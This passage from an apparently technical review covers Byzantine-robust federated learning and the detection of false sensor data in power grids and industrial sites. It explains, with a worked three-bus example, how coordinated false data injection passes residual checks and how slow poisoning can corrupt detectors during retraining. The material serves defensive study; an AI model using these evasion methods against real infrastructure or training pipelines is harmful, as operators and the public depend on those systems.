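Allouah and colleagues tested an extreme case in which each of ten honest participants had images of only one digit. They added between one and nine malicious participants, who reversed the direction of their updates. The server used nearest-neighbour mixing with Krum, trimmed mean or one of two medians. All four combinations failed once more than a quarter of the participants were malicious, starting at four out of 14 (29%).

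Large differences between honest participants' data do not always make training fail. In another test, on a regression problem, seven honest participants had just one data point each, and three other participants were malicious. Mixing followed by trimmed mean still trained a useful model, although training was slower.

The researchers also proved when robust training is certain to work. The rule's robustness coefficient must satisfy *κB*² < 1, and the remaining error is then at most proportional to *κG*²/(1 − *κB*²). For trimmed mean, the proven value of *κ* is

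*κ* = 6*f*(*n* − *f*) / (*n* − 2*f*)²

With 40 sites, this is 0.35 for two malicious sites and 0.58 for three. If *B*² = 2, the guarantee therefore covers at most two malicious sites, while the impossibility result starts at ten. For three to nine malicious sites, the company would have to rely on experiments.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) prove in *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* that shortening the longest updates before combining them can improve on the 2023 lower limit on the error, if honest gradients are not too large when training starts. With 40 sites and an allowance for four attackers, the server would cut the seven longest updates to the length of the eighth longest, so no malicious update could be longer than the longest honest one. A company that retrains a good existing model might meet the condition on honest gradients, provided the existing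 model is not already poisoned.

They compared this method with a length limit that stayed the same in every round. A fixed limit that suited one level of difference between participants often did badly at another. One fixed limit also worked well against reversed updates but failed completely against false labels.

### Guessing the number of attackers

Many of these rules need an estimate of how many sites are malicious. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, worked out what happens if the estimate is wrong. If the server allows for *f̂* malicious sites and there are really *f*, two cases are possible. When *f̂* is too low, the error can be arbitrarily large. When it is high enough, the worst-case squared error of the best rule is proportional to

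*f̂* / (*n* − *f* − *f̂*)

multiplied by the variance of the honest updates. Suppose 4 of the company's 40 sites are malicious. The fraction is 0.125 if the server allows for 4 and 0.5 if it allows for 12, so excessive caution makes the limit on the squared error four times as high.

Chen and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10 with 16 participants, using trimmed mean. In half of the tests, four participants sent random numbers instead of genuine updates. The table shows the models' accuracy. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

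| Attackers the server allowed for | None present, very different data | None present, similar data | Four present, very different data | Four present, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 78.3% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

When there were four attackers, allowing for only three ruined the model. Allowing for too many did little harm when the participants had similar data. But when their data was very different, allowing for seven attackers reduced accuracy by 22 percentage points even though nobody was attacking.

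*On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* (Yang, Shi and Li, 2025) proves that this loss is unavoidable in the worst case. The more malicious participants a rule can tolerate, the larger its worst-case error when there are none. A rule that tolerates 12 malicious sites cannot give much weight to any 12 sites, because they might all be malicious. If 12 honest sites are the only ones with old pumps, the model may learn little from them.

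This makes rare attacks on many sites particularly hard to plan for. If one software flaw could let an attacker into eight gateways at once, the company would have to allow for eight malicious sites all the time to be protected on the day someone used it. Doing so might worsen predictions for its most unusual sites even when there was no attack.

### Joint detection among sites with little data

Some sites have too few records to recognize their own poisoned data. In *Near Optimal Robust Federated Learning Against Data Poisoning Attack*, Yu and Fang developed a method for many such sites to detect it together. The server and the sites first train a discriminator, a model separate from the main one, to give outputs that differ as much as possible between sites. Sites whose outputs are far from the majority get less weight when the sites then train the main model.

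The researchers argue that this separates poisoned sites from honest ones better than comparing gradients. In tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images, the main model was more accurate, and attacks succeeded less often, than with Krum, the geometric median or an iterative filter.

They also calculated how much extra error an attack can cause. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the limit for their method is

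√(1/*γ*) + √(1/*r*) + √(*d*/(*mr*))

Here *r* is the number of records at each site, *m* is the number of sites, *d* describes the model's complexity, and *γ* is larger when honest sites are more alike. Adding sites shrinks only the last term, and Yu and Fang prove that no method can avoid the first two.

The middle term would be 0.1 if the company treated each of its 1,000 sensors as a separate participant with 100 records, and 0.02 if it treated each of its 40 sites as a participant with 2,500 records. Collecting more records at each site would reduce this term further but not the term for differences between sites, so an honest site unlike all the others would still risk being given less weight.

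The method also assumes that every site follows the procedure, even if its data is false. An attacker who controls a gateway could send false discriminator outputs as well.

### False data and false updates

This distinction may determine whether the company should use a robust rule at all. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) proves that plain averaging can be more robust than leading robust rules when some sites have false labels and honest sites differ enough, and confirms this in experiments. False labels can usually distort the update from a site that trains correctly only to a limited extent, while a robust rule may do more harm by ignoring honest sites. Shejwalkar and colleagues also found that simple averaging worked well despite falsified data.

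Participants who can send anything are more dangerous than those who can only poison their data. *Byzantine Failures Harm the Generalization of Robust Distributed Learning Algorithms* (2025) describes an attack by such participants that made models perform worse on new data than the best possible poisoning attack did. The paper suggests using zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that would let a site prove facts about its data without revealing it. Protected hardware that checks the training program, as in Sentinel, serves a similar purpose.

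If such checks forced every gateway to train correctly, the company might be able to return to averaging and keep the desert site's contribution. It would still have to reject physically impossible readings, because a false temperature of a million degrees can distort an update far more than a false label. Averaging would also do little to stop a backdoor.

### What the server cannot inspect

Privacy protection can hide the information that a robust rule needs. Wei and Liu explain that updates can reveal private training data, so some systems use secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of the updates. For example, two sites can agree on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each update then looks meaningless, but the sum is unchanged. The server can calculate an average, but not a median or the distance between two updates.

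One compromise is to reveal the sum for each small group of sites and apply a robust rule to those sums. As with bucketing, one malicious site spoils its whole group. Smaller groups tolerate more attackers but reveal more about each site. Cryptographic methods can also compute a robust rule without showing the server any individual updates, but they need more computation and communication.

Federated learning can require more communication than sending the raw data, which matters on slow links. A model with 100,000 parameters takes up about 400 kilobytes, so sending one update at 50 kilobits per second takes about a minute, and 100 rounds take almost two hours. If each of a site's 2,500 records held 100 readings, the raw data would take up about one megabyte, which the site could send in under three minutes. A company with records this small would need another reason to leave them at the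 sites, such as privacy.

Sites can compress updates that are too large to send in full, for instance by sending only some of the numbers. In *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning*, Gupta, Honsell and colleagues report that simply adding compression to a robust rule can severely weaken it. Compression adds noise, which makes malicious updates harder to detect. The researchers propose a training method called RoSDHB that combines compression with a robust rule more carefully.

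The server can also reduce communication by using only some of the sites in each round, but the sample may contain too many malicious ones. If 8 of the 40 sites are malicious and the server picks 10 at random, the chance that at least half of the chosen sites are malicious is about 1.5% in each round. The chance that this happens at least once in 100 rounds is 77%.

Judging a site by its own history is a good way to avoid mistaking a desert site for a malicious one, but seasons make this harder. The desert site's readings change gradually in one direction for months between January and July, and slow poisoning can look the same. Comparing each July with the previous one helps, but collecting enough data takes years, and new equipment can make old records useless.

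The company could instead compare sites that have similar climates and equipment. If five of its sites were in deserts, a hot July would affect all of them. But an attacker would need to control only three of those five to have a majority. Dividing sites into smaller, more similar groups makes honest sites easier to compare, but it also reduces the number of sites an attacker needs to outvote them.

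### What to measure at real sites

Most of the experiments described here divide a collection of images among simulated participants. Giving each participant images of only one digit is a severe test, but nobody knows whether substations differ from one another more or less than that. Ergisi and colleagues also used handwriting already divided by writer, which is more realistic, but handwriting doesn't change with weather or equipment wear, as data from physical systems can.

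The most useful evidence would be a record of the updates from a real group of sites over at least a year, with notes on weather, maintenance and equipment changes. Researchers could use it to estimate *G* and *B*, and from them the malicious share at which robust training might fail. They would need good reason to believe the sites were honest, because both limits describe only honest sites. Otherwise, an attacker could make honest sites seem more varied than they are.

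The same record would show how often each rule ignores an honest site. Researchers should report accuracy for every site, since an overall figure can hide a failure at one of them. If a model is right 98% of the time at 39 sites and 40% at a desert site, its average accuracy across the sites is still above 96%. Researchers could also add simulated attacks, such as copying one site or slowly shifting its readings, and check whether a rule that stops them still lets the model keep what it learned from the desert site.

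Operators could record what they find when they investigate an unusual site. If almost every case turns out to be weather, wear or a broken sensor, automatically excluding outliers will mostly remove data that nobody manipulated. The records would also show which extra information, such as a weather report or a maintenance log, engineers used to tell unusual sites from malicious ones.

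## Whether redundant sensors and physical laws expose false data

Engineers can also compare a suspicious reading with readings from other sensors on the same process. If a pump is filling a tank and the outlet is shut, the water level must rise at a rate that matches the flow meter. To pass this check, an attacker who reports a steady level would have to falsify the flow reading as well. False readings that pass these checks can still end up in the training data.

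### Predicting each sensor from the others

Engineers can use such relationships without writing down the physical laws. Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2018), in *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained a separate model for each sensor on past data from normal operation. The model *f*ₛ predicts the reading *y*ₛ of sensor *s* from the readings of all the other sensors, *y*₋ₛ. The detector raises an alert if the gap exceeds a threshold *τ*ₛ:

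|*f*ₛ(*y*₋ₛ) − *y*ₛ| > *τ*ₛ

An attacker who changes one sensor's reading can make another sensor look faulty, because the changed reading affects the value predicted for the other sensor. Finding the most damaging change that raises no alert is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Even so, Ghafouri and colleagues found very effective attacks on linear models and neural networks.

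They then lowered the thresholds of the sensors where an undetected attack would do the most harm and raised other thresholds to keep the number of false alarms about the same. This greatly reduced the damage.

### How many false sensors a known system can tolerate

Engineers who know a system's equations can get stronger guarantees. The state of a system is the set of quantities that determines what it will do next, such as positions and speeds. In a linear system, the state *x* and the reading *y*ᵢ of sensor *i* follow

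*x*(*k* + 1) = *A* *x*(*k*)

*y*ᵢ(*k*) = *C*ᵢ *x*(*k*) + *e*ᵢ(*k*)

Here *A* describes how the state changes from one time step to the next, and *C*ᵢ describes which quantities the sensor measures. The attacker adds *e*ᵢ, which is zero for an uncompromised sensor. A group of sensors observes the state if its readings over time are enough to calculate the state.

A system's state can be recovered despite *s* malicious sensors if and only if the state remains observable after removing any 2*s* sensors. *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (Mao, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) starts from this condition.

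To see why the number is 2*s*, suppose two states each fit the readings of all but at most *s* sensors. Then at most 2*s* sensors conflict with one state or the other, and both states fit the readings of the rest. If the remaining sensors are enough to determine the state, the two states must be the same.

A site where 25 sensors measure the same temperature can tolerate 12 malicious ones, because removing twice that many still leaves one. The quantity with the fewest sensors sets the limit. If only five of the 25 measure pressure and the other 20 reveal nothing about it, the site can tolerate only two malicious sensors. It can't tolerate three, because removing six could remove every pressure sensor.

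Detecting that something is wrong takes less redundancy than finding the true state. It only requires that the state can still be determined after removing any *s* sensors, because the unmanipulated sensors' readings will then be inconsistent with any false state. Even if 24 of 25 thermometers were manipulated, the remaining one would reveal a disagreement. This may be enough to protect training data, since the company can discard the disputed readings. However, an attacker could cause disagreements to make the company discard records of real faults.

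In *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019), Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues found a similar condition for attackers who also falsify commands to actuators. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) extends the 2*s* condition to a class of nonlinear systems. All of these results require a known model. Without one, an attacker may need to falsify only one sensor's records, as described earlier.

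### Searching for the false sensors

Even if a company knows that at most ten of its 50 sensors are malicious, it still has to find them. There are about 10.3 billion ways to choose ten sensors from 50, and a computer that tested a thousand combinations per second would need about 119 days to test them all. Checking the redundancy condition one combination at a time would take even longer, because there are about 47 trillion ways to remove 20 sensors from 50.

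Mao and colleagues proved that recovering the state is NP-hard and that checking the redundancy condition is similarly hard. Their proof for recovering the state uses a system in which nothing changes over time and the sensors measure different mixtures of the same quantities. Many real systems are easier because their behaviour splits into modes, each of which grows, fades or oscillates at its own rate.

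Mao and colleagues showed that the state can be found quickly if at least 2*s* + 1 sensors observe each mode. Each of these sensors can calculate the mode from its own readings. At most *s* of them are malicious, so at least *s* + 1 give the same correct value, and the majority value is correct. If no two modes share the same rate, this condition holds whenever the state can be recovered at all.

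Identical equipment can make it hard to recover individual values from a combined measurement. For example, if four identical tanks drain at the same rate, a sensor that measures a mixture of their levels cannot show the level of each tank, because all four levels fall in proportion.

For harder cases, Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues (2014), in *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks*, developed a solver that combines logic with numerical constraints. It looks for a state *x* and at most *s* suspects such that every other sensor satisfies

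‖*Y*ᵢ − *O*ᵢ*x*‖ ≤ noise limit for sensor *i*

*Y*ᵢ contains the sensor's recent readings, and *O*ᵢ*x* contains the readings that state *x* would produce.

This kind of solver saves time by reusing contradictions. If it finds that at least one of three particular sensors, out of 50, must be reporting false data, it can rule out every set of ten suspect sensors that includes none of the three. That eliminates about 5.2 billion combinations, or half the total.

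In simulations, the solver was about ten times faster than the alternatives. Shoukry and colleagues also tested a faster kind of method that replaces the yes-or-no choices with a smoother problem, but it sometimes gave wrong answers. Their solver is guaranteed to find a correct answer within a stated tolerance if the redundancy condition holds. But it must accept disagreements within the noise limit, so an attacker can still add small errors to the training data.

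### Dividing a large network into groups

Suo, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *How to Divide*, studied large networks in which each sensor must select which of its neighbours to treat as suspect. An existing method picks suspects one at a time by how much each would add to a total suspicion score. After each pick, it recalculates the scores of all remaining neighbours.

Their version groups sensors that observe the same quantities and, after each pick, recalculates scores only in the group it picked from. Choosing 40 suspects among 100 neighbours takes about 3,200 score calculations with the existing method, and about 900 with four groups of 25 and ten picks from each.

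The researchers simulated sensors tracking a moving vehicle. In a network of 500 sensors, the method greatly reduced the largest error in the estimates, but it remained higher than without an attack because some false values resembled noise. The paper gives no running times.

Suo and colleagues assume that the attacker controls at most half of each sensor's neighbours, picks them at random, and attacks every group with equal strength. An attacker who captures a gateway would control the same sensors all the time, and these might include every sensor that measures speed, so the method's guarantee would no longer apply.

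### Why coordinated changes pass the residual test

Power grids use a related check. A control centre estimates the voltage angle at each bus, a junction where lines, generators or customers connect. The angle describes the timing of the alternating voltage, and differences in angle drive power along the lines. In a simplified linear model, the meter readings *z* are

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

Here *x* contains the angles, *e* is noise, and *H* depends on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. The control centre finds the angles *x̂* that best fit the readings and calculates the residual, *z* − *Hx̂*. A large residual suggests a faulty meter or a false reading.

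Liu, Ning and Reiter showed in 2009 that an attacker who knows *H* can avoid this test. The attacker chooses a false change *c* in the angles and adds *Hc* to the readings. The best estimate becomes *x̂* + *c*, and the residual is

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

The attack leaves the residual unchanged. In a grid of three buses joined in a triangle by identical lines, the flow from bus 1 to bus 2 plus the flow from bus 2 to bus 3 must equal the flow from bus 1 to bus 3.

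| Flow | Honest readings | One meter changed | Coordinated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus 1 to bus 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Bus 1 to bus 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bus 2 to bus 3 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Result of the check | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Changing one meter's reading breaks the rule, but the coordinated change satisfies it because the altered readings describe a different, physically possible state with a lower angle at bus 2.

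The attacker must control every meter whose reading *Hc* changes. Adding meters therefore makes the attack harder, but the ones the attacker needs may be close together. Changing the angle at one bus affects only the flows on its own lines and the power that enters or leaves the grid there and at neighbouring buses. For a bus with two lines, that could mean four flow meters, one at each end of each line, and three meters for power entering or leaving. In a grid with 700 meters, these seven would be 1% of the total.

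### How well the attacker has to know the grid

Real grids are not exactly linear, so a change calculated with the simplified linear model can still cause an alert. El Mrabet and Ranganathan (2026), in *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system*, add that attackers would have difficulty obtaining the same state estimate as the operator.

*Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers with partial knowledge were the easiest to detect because they made large, mutually inconsistent changes. An attacker with full knowledge could move an estimated angle by 4 degrees in a realistic nonlinear model without changing the test result.

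The researchers also trained a detector on several kinds of attack in a simplified 14-bus grid. Using residuals, it caught 99% of careless changes to readings but only 7% of coordinated ones. The latter rate is hardly better than chance, since the detector also flagged 6% of normal data. Adding simulated network traffic data did not help.

An attacker may not need detailed knowledge of the grid to avoid detection. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) tested false readings on six simulated grids with 14 to 200 buses, without giving the attacker a detailed model. When the standard residual test was set to accept 95% of normal readings, it accepted more than 95% of the false ones. A detector trained on past readings accepted even more of them. Xiao and Weng conclude that better residual tests cannot solve the problem, because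 these false readings satisfy the same physical relationships as real ones.

### Detecting small and slow changes

Other tests look for states that are physically possible but unusual. In *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment for Detection of Low-Magnitude False Data Injection*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied small changes that shifted state estimates by more than 5% while the residual stayed near 0.00005. Their detector learns which combinations of readings hardly vary in normal operation and raises an alert when one of those combinations changes.

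Rescaling each sensor's readings separately, a common step in preparing data, can hide such changes because it breaks the physical relationships between the readings. In the triangle example, the unaltered flows of 3, 5 and 2 satisfy 3 − 5 + 2 = 0. Dividing all three by 10 keeps the sum at zero, but dividing them by 1, 2 and 4 gives 3 − 2.5 + 0.5 = 1. Li and colleagues therefore rescale all the readings from one moment by the same factor.

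In simulations of power grids with 14 to 118 buses, the detector was more reliable across grid sizes than four other machine-learning detectors. It worked with noise of up to about 1% of the grid's reference values, a level typical of the meters it uses. With more noise, none of the detectors could reliably separate attacks from normal variation.

The analysis assumes that the attacker must estimate the grid's structure, *H*, from noisy readings, which leaves a small trace. An attacker with four times as many past readings leaves a trace about half as large, and one who knew *H* exactly would leave none in the linear model. The check needs little computing. With 700 readings and 235 unknown quantities, it takes about 330,000 multiplications per run, plus occasional work to update its learned values.

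Hoque and colleagues compared two ways to detect gradual changes. A forecast test predicts the next state estimate and adds up the errors over time. A pattern test learns which combinations of angles and voltages normally occur together and measures how far each new estimate is from those combinations. The table shows how often each test detected an attack that slowly changed one angle. The researchers aimed for a false-alarm rate of 5%.

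| Change per time step | Forecast test, 14 buses | Pattern test, 14 buses | Forecast test, 118 buses | Pattern test, 118 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10° | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05° | 60% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.02° | 10% | 100% | 14% | 48% |

The forecast test starts to predict slow changes as it adapts to them. The pattern test does much better, but on the larger grid it missed about half of the slowest attacks. An attacker who changes the data from many buses together could also imitate a normal pattern.

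Mathematical guarantees for detecting attacks over time do not always cover slow poisoning. In *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems*, Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2025) developed a test that compares each state with a weighted average of recent ones. They proved that false alarms are rare if attacks are intermittent, and that missed attacks are rare if the attacker adds at least a certain amount of disturbance. Slow poisoning can fail to meet both conditions, because it can be continuous and add less disturbance than the second requires.

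### When detectors learn from readings that passed

Grid detectors need retraining because grids change. Hoque and colleagues tested their detector on a public dataset of power measurements and network traffic. It scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, but they had split the data at random, so some test samples were almost identical to training samples from half a second earlier. When they trained it only on earlier data and tested it on later data, its average score fell to 0.88. Scores also fell for four other types of model.

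Even 0.88 may be too high. The dataset contains a separate recording for each type of attack, so a model might learn to recognize the recording instead of the attack.

An attacker can poison the physical checks themselves when they are retrained, as with other detectors. Hoque and colleagues fitted their pattern test to clean simulated data. An operator would have to fit it to stored readings, and if those included enough slow attacks, the test could learn to treat the false pattern as normal.

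One of their experiments shows how this could happen. Their best version of the pattern test for the 14-bus grid used six main patterns of variation. When the test used all 27 possible patterns, it no longer detected slow attacks, because the attacker's change fitted the patterns it had learned.

Li and colleagues' method has a similar weakness. It subtracts the average of recent readings, which includes any false ones. If the attacker makes the same change in *k* of the last *t* sets of readings, the remaining trace is

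(1 − *k*/*t*) × original trace

An attack that covers 90% of the period leaves only 10% of the trace. Calculating the average from older, trusted data would avoid this until that data went out of date.

Jean and Kuniyilh's backdoor in a power-grid fault detector, described earlier, relied on slight changes to training samples. A physical check could remove such samples only if the changes were larger than normal noise and made the readings inconsistent with each other. It would not detect false labels on genuine readings. Checking live readings would not stop an attacker who later altered them in the historian, so the company would have to check the stored readings again before each training run.

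Physical checks can still make poisoning harder. In Hoque and colleagues' 118-bus grid, 700 meter readings depend on 235 quantities, so an attacker can choose only 235 values freely and still pass the residual test. The pattern test would restrict the attacker further, because it reduced normal variation to eight main patterns. The remaining choices may be enough to poison a model, depending on what the model does.

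### Which sites benefit

Physical checks protect best when many sensors measure related quantities, engineers know the equations linking those quantities, and one break-in cannot expose all the sensors. According to El Mrabet and Ranganathan, more than 2,500 devices in the North American grid measure voltages and currents 30 to 60 times per second. These devices produce about 1.5 terabytes of data per month, so even simple checks need fast algorithms. El Mrabet and Ranganathan also warn that missing readings and changes in normal behaviour make anomalies harder to detect.

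A remote pumping station might have only one level sensor and one flow meter. If their readings conflict, the company running the station knows that something is wrong but not which reading to trust. If no other sensor measures the same quantity, the company may have no way to check a reading.

Changes in equipment can make an honest reading look false. If engineers modify the line between buses 1 and 2 in the earlier triangle so that it carries twice as much power at the same angles, the honest flows become 6, 5 and 2, the same readings that the table shows for one falsified meter. The company would then raise a false alarm unless it had updated its model. If it automatically learned a new model from the readings, it might accept a real attack as a change in equipment. A maintenance record that the attacker cannot alter would show whether the line had been modified.

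An attacker who captures one of the company's 40 gateways can make the readings from all 25 sensors at that site agree, so adding sensors behind the same gateway does not help expose false data. Sending some readings through a separate gateway could help more.

Physical connections between sites can also expose false data. For example, a power line between two substations has a meter at each end, and the two readings must match apart from known losses. An attacker who captures one substation's gateway cannot falsify its reading without creating a mismatch with the reading at the other end. The attacker could still report a false transformer temperature, because no sensor at another site measures it.

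### Testing the checks through retraining

A useful experiment would follow false readings from the sensor to the trained model. Researchers could use a test grid or water plant with real controllers and network traffic, and retrain a fault detector or load-forecasting model every month on the readings that passed physical checks. They would then repeat the same attacks without the checks and compare how much the model's predictions changed in each case.

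The attacks should range from one sensor to a whole site to several neighbouring sites. Some attackers should have an exact model of the plant, and others only old readings. Researchers should change the equipment during the experiment to find out how often the checks reject genuine readings and whether the changes can conceal an attack. They should count discarded fault records separately.

The most informative measure of the checks would be how much more data an attacker has to falsify to cause the same harm when they are in place. If an attack that needed 100 false records without the checks needed 10,000 with them, the checks would be a strong defence even if some false readings passed. If an attacker who controlled one gateway still needed only 100, the company would have to rely on sensors or records outside that gateway's control.
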